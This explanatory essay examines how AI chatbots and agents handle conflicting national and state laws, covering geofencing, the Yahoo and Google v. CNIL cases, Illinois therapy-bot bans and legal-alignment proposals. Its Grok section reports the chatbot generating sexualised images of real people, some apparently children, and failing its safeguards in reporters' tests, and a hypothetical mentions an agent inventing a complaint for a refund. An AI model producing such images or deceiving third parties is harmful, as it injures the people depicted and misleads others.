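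A user's language is an unreliable guide to their location, even when guesses based on it are often right. A nurse in Kansas City who asks about overtime in Chinese needs American rules, and the language doesn't show whether the nurse is in Kansas or Missouri. Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *INCLUDE-2.0* about languages that many countries share, such as Spanish and Arabic. The language alone cannot determine the answer to a question about speed limits or the voting age.

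Wang and Suresh recommend that a chatbot either ask for the location or say which place its answer covers. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) gives the example of a tenant whose landlord will not repair the heating. A bad answer states a general 30-day deadline for filing a claim. A better one explains the usual steps for requesting a repair, then asks where the tenant lives and when they gave notice before naming a deadline. Frequent questions become tiresome, so a chatbot should ask about location only when it could change the answer.

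### Whose law governs

Knowing the user's location does not settle which law applies. Linna and Linna (2025) point out in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* that a court first decides whether it has authority to hear a case and then which country's law to use, so it can end up applying another country's law. The choice of law depends on facts linking the dispute to a place, such as where a person habitually lives or where damage occurred, and judges often have some discretion in weighing them.

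Return to the Missouri resident at work in Kansas. Suppose the chatbot comes from a company in California and gives her bad advice, which costs her money from a Missouri bank account. Four common tests give different results:

- Residence points to Missouri, where she lives.
- The place of harm is probably Missouri, where she lost the money, though a lawyer could argue for Kansas, where she followed the advice.
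- The company's seat points to California.
- Targeting asks which markets the company set out to serve. If it advertises and sells subscriptions in both Kansas and Missouri, this test could point to either.

In a private lawsuit, a court usually chooses one law for each disputed issue. But regulators enforce their own statutes, so those in several states may each have a valid claim to regulate the same conversation. The company then has to test all of those rules for true conflicts.

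Some laws combine several of these tests. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers a company's processing of personal data in connection with an office in the EU, even if the processing takes place elsewhere. It also covers companies with no EU office if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2019) reproduces these provisions, which do not require the person to be an EU resident. But offering services from outside counts only if the company evidently intends to serve people in the EU.

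### How courts came to accept location-based blocking

In 2000, two French groups that campaign against antisemitism sued Yahoo in Paris because people were selling Nazi memorabilia on its American auction site. Displaying such objects was a crime in France. Yahoo replied that it aimed the site at Americans, that its servers were in the United States, that the First Amendment protected the listings, and that it had no technical means of keeping French users out.

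The County Court of Paris rejected these arguments in its *Interim Court Order* (2000). The display caused harm in France, and Yahoo knew it was reaching people there because it showed French-language advertisements to visitors who connected from France. The court relied on both the place of harm and something close to targeting.

Three court-appointed experts assessed how many French users Yahoo could block. French internet providers told them that about 80% of customers' connections had recognisably French addresses, and the providers' association covered 87% of home users. Multiplying these figures gives roughly 70%, the share of French users the experts estimated Yahoo could identify. Addresses didn't identify AOL's French customers, because their connections appeared to come from Virginia. The experts rejected satellite positioning and suggested that Yahoo ask visitors with unclear addresses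 to declare their nationality. They thought the combined measures would be 90% effective, according to Religion News Service (2000), and the court gave Yahoo three months to comply.

Yahoo then sued in the United States. According to EFF's collection of case documents, a federal court refused to enforce the French order in 2001, but an appeals court reversed that decision in 2004 because the lower court lacked jurisdiction over the French groups. A larger panel of the appeals court dismissed the suit in 2006 without settling the free-speech question. A country may therefore claim authority over a foreign website but have trouble enforcing its orders abroad.

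The later *Google v. CNIL* case concerned the right to have certain search results about oneself removed. CNIL, the French data-protection authority, fined Google €100,000 for removing such results from only some national versions of its search engine. In 2019 the EU's top court held that EU law did not require worldwide removal. According to the text reprinted in *Google v. CNIL* (2020), Google had to remove the results from the versions for all EU countries and take measures to deter people in the EU from reaching them another way.

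Those measures had to prevent access or at least "seriously discourage" it. An imperfect filter could meet this standard, but the court set no minimum success rate and left the French courts to judge Google's methods. The ruling did not forbid worldwide removal. According to CNIL's *Right to be forgotten*, the authority can still order it when a particular case justifies doing so.

Under the two cases, blocking users by location is a reasonable way to respect national borders, at least in Europe, even though some users will get round it. Identifying a user's country from an internet address has become much more reliable since 2000, but identifying a US state is still only about as reliable as identifying a French connection was then. US courts also need not accept the European standard.

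### When an agent acts across state lines

An AI agent, a system that takes actions for its user, can involve the law of a place the user never visits. Suppose somebody in Missouri asks an agent running on servers in Virginia to dispute a bill with a hotel in California. If the hotel's website looks up the agent's internet address, it may place the customer in Virginia, as happened with AOL's French customers in 2000. The agent could tell the hotel which state the user is in without giving a home address.

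When an agent deals with a California hotel for a user in Missouri, different parts of the task may fall under different laws. Missouri has a strong claim to regulate what the agent must tell its user, because the user loses money there if the agent pays too much. California has a strong claim to regulate how the agent treats the hotel, which would bear the loss if the agent invented a complaint to get a refund.

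The question is harder if the agent records a phone call. Missouri generally lets one party record a call without telling the other, but California requires everyone's consent to record a confidential call. In *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), California's Supreme Court applied the state's rule to a brokerage whose Georgia office had recorded calls with clients in California, although Georgia required only one party's consent. The court refused to award damages for past calls. The agent can obey both states' laws by asking for consent if it knows it is speaking to somebody in California. The hotel's address is easy to find, but the person who answers may work in a call centre in another state.

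## Choosing between one strict rule, local versions and withdrawal

A company that faces a strict rule in one jurisdiction can follow that rule everywhere, run a local version of the system there, or withdraw the feature or the whole product from that jurisdiction. Most large products end up with a mixture of these because the company chooses separately for each rule.

Applying the strictest rule everywhere is the simplest option to run. Engineers build and test one behaviour, the company does not need to know where anybody is, and a user gains nothing by pretending to be in another state. But people in places with looser laws lose something their own law allows. Early in 2001, after the Paris court's order, Yahoo banned most Nazi memorabilia from its American auction site for everyone. Yahoo told American courts that the French order was not the reason, but either way, American sellers could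 no longer use the site to sell most of these items, which were legal in the United States.

A local version leaves people in other places unaffected, but the company has to locate its users and maintain two versions. Withdrawal spares it the work of building a local version, which matters most to a small firm that can't afford a fine or can't tell what a new law means. To withdraw an online product, though, the company has to block users by location (geofencing), and it still gets some users' locations wrong.

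### X's partial geofence for Grok

X, Elon Musk's social network, tried a mixture of these approaches in January 2026. Around 29 December 2025, Musk had announced that X users could ask the chatbot Grok to edit images posted on the platform. People used it to make women and children in photographs appear undressed. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to depict children, according to the Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026).

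On 14 January X announced two restrictions, which the German broadcaster DW quoted. The first, which applied to all users, stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The second blocked people from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear, but only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". X therefore adopted one strict rule for edits and a geofence for new images. Some news reports confused the two. For example, *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* (Kurtenbach, 2026) described the limit on edits as the local one.

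X did not name the jurisdictions, so an outsider who got a forbidden-looking image from Grok could not tell whether the geofence had failed or X considered the image legal there. Nine Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain faced this problem when they asked Grok to put clothed photographs of themselves and one another into sexualised or humiliating poses. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don't consent* reports that Grok produced such images for 45 of 55 prompts in mid-January and 29 of 43 in late January, while ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests. The reporters did not ask for full nudity, so some of the images may have been legal.

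Lawyers for X and xAI, the company that develops Grok, later told a Dutch foundation that safeguards against images of real people in revealing clothing had applied worldwide since at least 20 January. If so, X dropped its geofence within a week. But Reuters ran its second round of tests on 27 and 28 January, when the worldwide safeguards should already have been working. Those results suggest that adopting the strictest common rule does not ensure that the safeguards work.

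Offlimits, the foundation that took the companies to court in Amsterdam, campaigns against online abuse. On 9 March it used Grok to turn a photograph of a real man into a sexualised video of him, and Grok did not check whether he had consented. The court found that the companies had not shown their safeguards to be effective. On 26 March it banned them from using Grok to undress residents of the Netherlands without their consent. Golunova (2026), in *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*, puts the penalty at €100,000 a day, up to €10 million.

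This order is hard to follow with an ordinary geofence because it protects the person in the picture, wherever the user is. Somebody in Texas could upload a photograph of a woman from Utrecht, and the user's internet address would not show where she lives. Offlimits, which was on the winning side, concluded that Grok could no longer offer the function anywhere in the world (Offlimits, 2026), but the ban on undressing people names only residents of the Netherlands. X could in principle ask for proof of consent or residence for everybody pictured. Without such a check, a worldwide block is the only dependable way to comply.

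Governments disagreed about whether X had done enough. Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks on Grok after the January announcement. The European Commission opened an investigation on 26 January, and an official said X's measures had not convinced the Commission, according to a news story reposted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (*EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X over sexually explicit images*). The investigation was unfinished on 3 December, according to Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026). Ofcom, Britain's regulator, had made no finding by mid-October, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026).

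The EU added a ban on nudification apps to its AI Act. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps* dates the ban to 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems put on the EU market to create sexual images of people without their consent and, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026), systems sold without reasonable safety measures against such images. The developer of a general image generator can therefore stay on the EU market by building adequate safeguards, but an app made for undressing people must be withdrawn. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed the new ban and would rather the Commission enforced existing law.

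### Therapy chatbots after the Illinois ban

In August 2025 Illinois prohibited companies from offering therapy "to the public in this State", including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it (quoted in AEI's *Illinois Bans AI Therapy*). The law took effect immediately. Nevada had already banned AI systems programmed to provide what would count as professional mental health care if a person provided it, while Utah only regulated disclosure and user data, according to DLA Piper (2025). The maximum fine is $10,000 in Illinois and $15,000 in Nevada.

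The small company behind Ash, an app marketed as the first AI designed for therapy, withdrew it from Illinois. Axios reported that people in the state who tried to set up a profile got a message saying that Illinois was still working out its policy. A later message urged them to email their legislators.

Earkick, whose chatbot looks like a cartoon panda, stayed in Illinois, though its chief executive, Karin Andrea Stephan, found much of the law "very muddy". In September 2025 the company changed its website's description of the panda from "empathetic AI counselor" to "chatbot for self care", according to Shastri (2025), in *People are talking to this AI startup's cartoon panda as if it's*. Every visitor saw the new description, so Earkick had applied the strictest rule to its advertising everywhere.

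New wording may not be enough, because the Illinois clause covers providing therapy as well as advertising it, and a regulator could still decide that the panda's conversations amount to therapy. Nevada's law likewise has separate rules for what a system is programmed to do and what its provider claims. Earkick's change helps only with the claims. To deal with the rest, a company would have to change how the chatbot responds to someone who describes symptoms or asks for treatment.

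Many of these laws do not cover general chatbots such as ChatGPT, which an unknown number of people use for emotional support. Someone in Illinois who is blocked from Ash can use one of these chatbots instead, a complaint Ash's message included. The state may therefore have moved some people from a specialised product to a general one, and the general one is not obviously safer.

Nicholas Jacobson, a clinical psychologist at Dartmouth College, raised a different objection, that Illinois offered no clear way to submit evidence that an app is safe and effective. Jacobson's laboratory tested a therapy chatbot in a randomised trial in which staff monitored every conversation. After eight weeks, its users had meaningfully fewer symptoms than people who did not use it. Under a ban of this kind, good trial results do not give a company any more choices.

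Withdrawal also becomes less attractive as more states pass similar laws. Several states took up the subject in 2026, according to Pluribus News' *Can a chatbot be your therapist?*. A company that pulls its app from every state with such a law could run out of places to sell it, and a redesign would eventually make more sense.

### Delaying a feature in Europe

A company can also withdraw temporarily while it works out what a law requires. In June 2024 Apple announced that it would hold back Apple Intelligence, its package of AI features, from the EU that year. It blamed the Digital Markets Act, which makes the largest technology companies open parts of their products to competitors. Apple released the first features on iPhones in the US in October 2024 and in the EU in spring 2025. It did not release French, German and Italian versions anywhere until that spring, so the law probably delayed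 the features for speakers of those languages by less than five months.

The delay does not show that Apple was unable to comply in 2024. Companies have other reasons to withdraw, such as to pressure lawmakers. Ash asked its blocked users to lobby. Pornhub, a pornography site, blocks most US states that have age-verification laws. *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) says it may have done so partly to lead its industry's legal fight against those laws. A government that hears of a withdrawal should find out which duty the company could not meet and what meeting it would have cost.

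### How well a geofence holds

Age-verification laws provide the best evidence on what people do when a website blocks their state. Since 2023, 25 states have required pornography sites to check that users are adults, for example by asking for government identification. Some sites complied by checking ages or blocking the state, while others ignored the laws. Users could get past a block with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their traffic through a computer elsewhere so that they appear to be there.

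Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026), in *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, used Google search data and a method called synthetic control. They compared each state that had a law with a weighted blend of states that didn't, choosing the weights so that the blend matched the state's searches before the law. Suppose one state's searches used to match a blend of 60% Iowa and 40% Maine. If the blend stays at 100 after the law takes effect and the state's searches fall to 49, the estimated effect is a 51% drop.

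After three months, searches for the largest site that complied had fallen by that amount, while searches for a large site that did not comply had risen by 48.1% and searches for VPNs by 23.6%. The team registered its design in advance and got similar results when it repeated the analysis with many other reasonable choices. An event study from the Phoenix Center, a think tank, also found a 47% jump in searches for VPNs in the week a law took effect.

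Search data cannot show how much people kept using the blocked site. Google assigns searches to a state by internet address, so a VPN user may appear to be elsewhere. Brown and colleagues avoided this problem with browsing records from a panel of about 550,000 US users, whose home locations did not depend on their internet addresses. They compared changes in browsing in states where Pornhub had shut down with changes over the same weeks in states where it had not.

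The table shows what happened to time spent on the 25 most popular pornography sites, four to eight weeks after the restrictions began.

| What happened to the time | Share of all time on the 25 sites | Share of time on sites that complied |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed on sites that ignored the law | 49% | Not applicable |
| Stayed on sites that complied, mainly through VPNs | 31% | 59% |
| Moved to sites that ignored the law | 10% | 21% |
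| Stopped | 10% | 21% |

The last column is relevant to a company considering a geofence, since it shows that more than half of the time spent on the restricted sites continued despite the restrictions. A legislator would care more about the middle column, which shows that total use fell by only about 10%, largely because half of it had been on sites that ignored the law from the start.

The study has several limits. The researchers inferred VPN use from continued time on restricted sites, and they could not see private browsing. Desktop computers made up 87% of the devices. The panel included only adults, so the results for young adults, who got around the blocks more than people aged 25 to 44 did, are only indirect evidence about teenagers.

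The percentages would not carry over to a chatbot, but people can get round a chatbot's geofence in the same ways. A paid chatbot's geofence should be harder to get round than a free website's because the company can also check the billing address, which a VPN does not change. A model that people download and run on their own computers would be almost impossible to geofence. Ash's users in Illinois may not bother with a VPN because they can use general chatbots instead.

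Users are probably less likely to get around a local version than a complete block, as long as they do not much mind how the local version differs from the standard one. People will install a VPN to reach a product they want, but few would do so to avoid a sentence saying that a chatbot is not human. More would do so if the local version refused popular requests.

The company does not necessarily break the law if some residents get past its filter. The standard in the Google case allows for an imperfect filter, and a company that blocks Illinois addresses can at least argue that it no longer offers therapy to the public there. A law that made a company liable for every resident who got through would be a much stronger reason to change the product everywhere.

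### When one jurisdiction's rule spreads

In 2012 the legal scholar Anu Bradford called companies' habit of following EU rules worldwide the "Brussels effect". Bradford argues that it requires a large market, a government able to enforce strict rules, customers who cannot easily move out of that government's reach, and a product that is costly to divide into regional versions. If any of these conditions is missing, a company is more likely to make a local version, leave or ignore the rule.

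Illinois has about 4% of the US population, so Ash could leave and keep most of its possible customers. Losing California, with about 12%, or the EU would hurt much more. Enforcement can fail even inside the state. The Czech-based owner of XVideos and XNXX, two of the largest pornography sites, ignored the age-verification laws during the period that Brown and colleagues studied and faced little legal trouble. Florida and other states sued later.

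Rules spread most easily when they concern something a company cannot sensibly divide by location. The safety framework that California requires, for example, describes how a developer handles a model used in every state, and people outside California can read it too. A developer has little reason to write a second framework for New York if the first can meet both states' requirements.

Labels on AI-generated images are hard to limit to one region for another reason. Since 2 August 2026 the EU has required machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Someone may make a picture in Ohio and post it where Europeans see it, so marking every picture is easier than guessing which ones will reach Europe. The same EU rules require chatbots to tell users that they are dealing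 with AI. A company could show that notice only in Europe and the US states that require one, but this would save almost nothing.

Grok's worldwide safeguards are weaker evidence of one jurisdiction's influence, because by the end of January 2026 X was under pressure from the EU, Britain, several Asian governments and 35 US state attorneys general.

A strict rule can also spread through legislatures. Pornhub responded to Louisiana's age-verification law by using an outside verification service only in that state, rather than checking ages across the country. But 24 other states passed similar laws, most of them closely following Louisiana's wording. This kind of spread is slower and less predictable for a company. A local version made for one state may cover half the country three years later, and it might then be simpler to make it the standard version.

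### Matching the response to the rule

The choice depends mostly on the kind of rule, and then on how much each option would cost. If the rule forbids an output, the company also has to consider whom the rule protects. A geofence relies on an estimate of the user's location, so it can work if the rule protects the user but is little help if the rule protects somebody in a photograph, who may be somewhere else.

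One law can belong in two rows of the table below, depending on the product. The EU's ban on undressing tools prohibits an app built for that purpose entirely, but for a general image generator it restricts which images the tool may produce.

| Type of rule | Usual response | Why | When to do something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | One reporting process that meets the shortest deadlines | The system's behaviour does not change, and nobody has to locate users | Add local filings where a state wants extra details |
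| Disclosure | The same notice everywhere | It costs little, and location errors do no harm | Make local versions if the required wordings clash or a notice would be untrue elsewhere |
| Forbidden output that harms someone other than the user | Block it everywhere | The user's location does not show where the victim lives | Limit the block only if the company can reliably identify the people protected |
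| Forbidden output, where the rule protects the user or the local public | Local version | People elsewhere keep what their law allows | Block it everywhere if few people want it or it is harmful anywhere; withdraw the feature if the filter is too unreliable for the penalty |
| Forbidden product | Withdraw from that jurisdiction | A local version of the same product would still be illegal | Redesign the product if the law allows it with safeguards or a licensed professional, or if many states adopt the ban |

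## What the model should do when rules conflict during use

A company can plan only for conflicts that somebody has noticed. Its lawyers may have dealt with hiring in Colorado and therapy in Illinois, but eventually a user will ask for something that involves two laws nobody has compared. The model has to respond within seconds, using only the conversation, its instructions and whatever its tools can find. Engineers can't write a rule for each of these conflicts, but they can decide how the model should approach them.

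### Four positions

The model could obey local law, follow its deployer's instructions, keep a fixed core of behaviour everywhere and vary the rest, or decline and refer the matter to a person.

Researchers have worked out the case for obeying the law in the most detail. As AI agents learn to do expert work on a computer, they also become able to commit the crimes that people commit with computers, so *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing agents to obey human laws. Such an agent would refuse illegal orders and would not use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. For example, an agent told to raise a restaurant's online ratings would not write fake reviews.

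*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to AI systems in general. In one version of its approach, a system follows the rules that would bind a person doing the same task, whether or not those rules formally apply to software.

Their main argument is that law is more legitimate than company policy. Companies write most of the policies that now shape how models behave, and the public has little say in them. In a democracy, people can vote out legislators who pass a bad law, comment on proposed regulations and challenge decisions in court. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, add that training a model on law has practical advantages over training it on moral principles. Law comes from a limited set of written sources and is usually clearer about what it forbids, and courts can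 settle disputes about its meaning. Kolt and colleagues treat law as a minimum, so a model could also meet higher ethical standards.

"Obey the law" is incomplete advice when laws differ, because the tests for which place's law applies can give different answers. Kolt and colleagues leave open which test a model should use, and whether legislators, courts, developers or users should choose it.

A deployer is often better placed to choose than the model is. A bank, for example, knows where it has a licence and who its customers are, and it employs lawyers. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) points out that a model rarely knows the user's full situation or what safeguards exist outside the conversation. OpenAI's Model Spec is a public description of how its models should behave. The October 2025 edition sets out a "chain of command" that gives deployers, which it calls developers,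 broad latitude because OpenAI expects those that restrict their users too much to lose business to competitors (OpenAI, 2025).

But competition doesn't protect third parties when a deployer and its customer both want to cheat them. It also doesn't protect users when a government gives every deployer in the country the same order.

With a fixed core, a company decides that its model will never do certain things anywhere, such as help to build a biological weapon, but lets language, tone and less serious rules vary. This protects people from bad deployers and, to some extent, from bad laws. Users and governments can read the core in advance and know what to expect. But because a company writes the core, this approach brings back the problem of legitimacy that supporters of legal alignment set out to solve.

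Declining makes most sense when a mistake would be hard to undo. A person can then spend more time on it, look up the law and take responsibility for the decision. Human agents sometimes have a legal duty to check with the person they act for, and Kolt and colleagues suggest that this body of law could guide AI systems too.

The difficulty with referring unforeseen conflicts to staff is the number of cases. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations a day and one in 10,000 raises such a conflict. Staff would receive 1,000 cases a day, and at 20 minutes each, the company would need about 42 people working on them full time. O'Keefe and colleagues likewise warn in their workshop report that an agent that consulted a lawyer on every legal question would lose much of its usefulness.

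### What developers have published

OpenAI has published the most specific rules on local law, and they combine a fixed core with deference to deployers. The current Model Spec, dated 29 October 2026, organises its guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with the previous edition and found that the "red-line principles", OpenAI's name for its fixed core and related promises, were unchanged. The ranking of instructions was also essentially the same. Root rules, which nobody can override in a conversation, come first, followed by instructions from OpenAI, deployers and users. The new edition puts more emphasis on "violating applicable laws" as something that root rules exist to prevent.

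OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) explains how the company adapts its models to particular countries. OpenAI was then piloting a student version of ChatGPT in Estonia that follows the local curriculum. The table draws on both this statement and the Model Spec.

| Subject | OpenAI's published rule | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking the law | Hard rules, which deployers and users cannot override, include rules against it | All deployments |
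| Severe harm, persecution, mass surveillance, "eroding participation in civic processes" | OpenAI will not allow its models to be used for these | All deployments |
| Language and tone | May vary from place to place | OpenAI's own consumer products |
| Facts | Localisation "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented" | OpenAI's own consumer products |
| Omissions that a law requires | "transparently indicated to the user in each model response", with the type of information and the reason | OpenAI's own consumer products |
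| Information added for a local version | Also identified to the user | OpenAI's own consumer products |

In the statement, OpenAI promises that localisation will not override the Model Spec's binding rules, but the red-line principles add an exception, "except as it relates to legal compliance". Somebody who read only the statement could conclude that no local law will make ChatGPT less objective, when the exception leaves room for that. The exception also makes the promise to mark omissions more important, since a notice may be the only sign that a law has changed an answer.

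That promise does not extend to other companies' products. OpenAI encouraged deployers to follow its transparency principles but did not require them to. A newspaper or phone company could therefore run a chatbot on the same model and leave out the same facts without telling anybody.

These documents describe intended behaviour. The October 2026 edition still warns that OpenAI's models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as quoted in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). OpenAI says one reason is that training can never cover every unusual situation that comes up in real use. Unforeseen conflicts between laws are probably among those it missed. An outsider could at least check the promise about omissions by asking ChatGPT the same question from two countries and looking for a notice.

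Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude emphasises character and virtue, whereas OpenAI's document consists mostly of rules about actions. A model trained on Anthropic's approach presumably has more room for judgement in an unforeseen conflict, but its response may be harder to predict. Anthropic's original constitution drew some principles from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, but Kolt and colleagues note that the revised version does not incorporate such texts. They also cite Google's usage policy as an example of a rule against using AI for illegal activities. Such a policy binds the customer and does not specify what the model should do when two laws conflict.

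Frontier developers around the world have begun to publish model specifications, but *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) found little independent guidance on how to write them.

### Three cases

#### A request that is illegal where the company is based

Suppose a woman in California asks an Italian company's chatbot how surrogacy contracts work, then asks it to find an agency and arrange a meeting. Surrogacy is legal in California, but Italy's Law 40 of 2004 punishes anyone who carries out, organises or advertises it.

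These laws do not conflict, because the company can obey both by refusing to help. But if it refuses every request, an Italian law keeps a Californian from getting information about a contract that her own state permits.

The two parts of the request deserve different answers. Explaining how the contracts work probably does not count as organising surrogacy, but arranging the meeting might well count, and recommending a particular agency could look like advertising. An Italian court might decide that the law does not cover helping somebody in California, but the company should not have its model rely on that during a conversation.

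A model told to obey the law of the place gets no clear instruction here, since "the place" could be California or Italy. Following the deployer works better if, for example, a Californian fertility clinic has put the model on its website, because the clinic knows its own law. But the clinic's instruction would not protect the Italian developer from prosecution in Italy. A fixed core helps little, since few companies would include surrogacy in it alongside weapons and mass surveillance. The best response is to explain the contracts, decline to arrange the meeting and say why. The woman can easily find an agency another way.

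#### A government order to suppress a political fact

Suppose a court finds that a country's last election was fraudulent, and the government orders chatbot companies not to mention the ruling. A user in the country asks who won.

A law-following model should not treat every official demand as law. A minister's letter may have no legal force, and even a formal order may violate the country's constitution. But if the order is valid, a model that simply obeys local law will leave out the ruling.

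Relying on the deployer could be worse. A local phone company worried about losing its licence might instruct its chatbot to call the election clean. OpenAI says objectivity is a default that explicit instructions can override, but the red lines against manipulation and against eroding civic participation should still stop the model from complying, because they apply to every deployment.

OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT are difficult to apply to this order. If ChatGPT reported the official result without the court's ruling, it would change the balance of facts, which localisation is not supposed to do. With a notice, the user would know that something was missing, but the remaining facts would still favour the government. It would be more honest for the model to decline the whole question and explain that local law prevents it from discussing court rulings on the election. The user would then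 know what to look for elsewhere. The explanation would also alert users whom a location check had wrongly placed in the country.

A model can comply with an order to leave out a fact by staying silent, but an order to state a falsehood would require it to deceive the user. No notice could correct the deception unless it contradicted the false statement.

#### Booking across a border under two consent rules

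EU data-protection law sets 16 as the age at which children can consent to an online service's use of their personal data, but lets countries set it as low as 13. Belgium chose 13 and Germany kept 16. Suppose a 14-year-old in Belgium asks an AI agent to enrol her in an online German course. The Munich company that runs the course asks every pupil to consent to voice recordings.

The girl is old enough to consent for herself under the Belgian minimum age, but under the German one a parent has to consent. The agent can satisfy both rules by asking a parent before it enrols her. That takes some time, and a parent who says no would overrule a choice that Belgian law may leave to her. These drawbacks are tolerable for a language course. If the agent handles thousands of such bookings, the company should have a lawyer find out which minimum age applies.

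The agent should not tick the consent box itself, whichever age is right. OpenAI's 2025 Spec gives a useful example in which a user asks for a business trip to London. The assistant lists the flights, the hotel and a $4,000 budget, then asks the user to confirm before it books anything. For the German course, the agent also needs to check whether the person giving the instructions is the person whose consent counts.

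The course's website might state that Belgian pupils don't need a parent. That could be correct, but it comes from a company that wants the booking. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, text on a web page had no authority to instruct the model, so the agent may use the statement as evidence but should not treat it as permission.

The laws would truly conflict if she wanted counselling instead, and one country required a parent's consent while the other forbade anyone to tell her parents without her permission. The agent could obey both laws if she agreed to tell them, but if she refused, it would have no lawful way to book that service. It should then stop before sending anyone her name or her reasons for seeking help, and suggest a service in her own country.

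### The objection that obedience serves repressive governments

When people carry out censorship, some material gets through because editors disagree about what an order covers and officials sometimes ignore violations. A model that always obeyed local law would have neither weakness, so it could enforce a repressive law better than the government's own staff. Even in democracies, people often resent perfect enforcement of laws they support, such as traffic laws, according to the workshop report from O'Keefe and colleagues. Participants discussed how automated compliance could enforce rules more aggressively than legislators intended.

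Supporters of legal alignment can reply that they never defended obedience to every government. Kolt and colleagues base the authority of law on how democratic societies make it, and they expect people to want legal compliance only if legitimate institutions enacted the rules, which rules out a dictator's decree. This is the right limit, but somebody then has to decide which governments and which laws are legitimate. Most countries are not simple cases, and even a democracy can pass a censorship law.

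Law can also restrain governments. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) want governments to verify that agents will obey the law, even when ordered to break it, before giving them official power. Suppose an official tells an agent to remove opposition supporters from the electoral roll. A human clerk might refuse out of conscience or fear of prison, but an agent built only to do what its user wants has neither motive. Legal action afterwards is a weak substitute because officials often have immunity and may expect a pardon. This is a good argument for law-following agents wherever rulers break their own laws, but such agents do not help people whose rulers have made repression legal.

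For those people, the fixed core matters more. A company can reasonably leave out a fact and say so, because a user with a visibly incomplete chatbot may be better off than one whose only choice is a local product that hides its omissions. Helping the government identify dissidents is different, because it harms people who may never have used the product, and a notice to the user doesn't protect them. OpenAI's red lines on persecution and mass surveillance cover this case, provided the company would rather lose the market than cross them.

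### The objection that the model usurps courts and legislatures

If the model chooses between two countries' laws, it makes a decision that judges normally make. The workshop report notes that designers would also have to choose how a model reads statutes, for example by their literal words or their purpose. Those choices can decide who wins a dispute, and a company might make them without telling anyone.

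One answer is that everyone who acts under law has to interpret it. A shopkeeper who refuses to post a knife abroad because of the law there has interpreted foreign law without taking over a court's role. The model could do the same by predicting what a court would decide, which is one of the methods O'Keefe and colleagues discuss, and a court could later correct its interpretation.

The comparison with the shopkeeper is weaker than it looks, though, because a model may repeat the same mistake in millions of conversations before a court hears of it, while a shopkeeper's mistake affects a few customers. People who receive a refusal rarely sue, so many mistakes would never reach a judge. Companies can reduce this problem by publishing the model's rules for choosing which law to follow and giving users a way to contest a refusal.

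OpenAI avoids part of the problem by limiting what its model may do about the law. The 2025 edition barred it from "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality", for instance by reporting a user to the police on its own initiative. The model may refuse to take part in something illegal but may not punish anyone. OpenAI also does not want its models to obey only the instructions they consider good for society, because the company would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". In the passages Mowshowitz quotes from the 2026 edition, OpenAI again tells the model not to replace people's decisions with its own judgement of what they or society should want.

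Refusing is not neutral either. In 2025, OpenAI told its models to "default to inaction" when two root-level principles conflict. Doing nothing complies with two prohibitions, but it breaks a law that requires the model to act. And when one country permits what another forbids, refusing gives the stricter legislature power over people who never elected it. For example, a model that refuses to help a Californian find a surrogate because Italy bans surrogacy is applying Italian law to someone who can't vote in Italy.

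The original proposal would make an AI agent a "legal actor" with duties but no rights. Some workshop participants also worried that this would draw attention away from the companies that build the agents. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines whether such a status could work and points to Spain, where the law recognises some entities without legal personality. Whatever the agent's status, a person at the company should be answerable for how the agent chooses among laws.

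Answering either objection makes the other stronger. A model can avoid serving repressive governments only if someone other than those governments judges their laws. But the more freely the model or its developer makes those judgments, the more it takes over the work of legislatures and courts. Companies can limit this problem by keeping the fixed core short. A ban on helping with persecution would override few laws that a democracy would pass, unlike a long list of the company's moral preferences.

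### A shared procedure, and where agreement ends

Supporters of all four positions could accept most of the following procedure for an unforeseen conflict:

1. Establish the facts that could change the answer, such as where the user is, who else the act would affect, and whether the user wants information or action.
2. Refuse anything that the fixed core forbids.
3. Look for one response that satisfies every law that could plausibly apply and still gives the user what they need.
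4. If there isn't one, do the part of the task that all of those laws allow, and put off any step that would be hard to undo.
5. Tell the user what kind of thing is missing and which kind of rule caused the omission.
6. Pass the rest to somebody with authority to decide. For the German course this is a parent, and for the surrogacy request it is the company's legal staff. Record the answer so that the model can use it next time.

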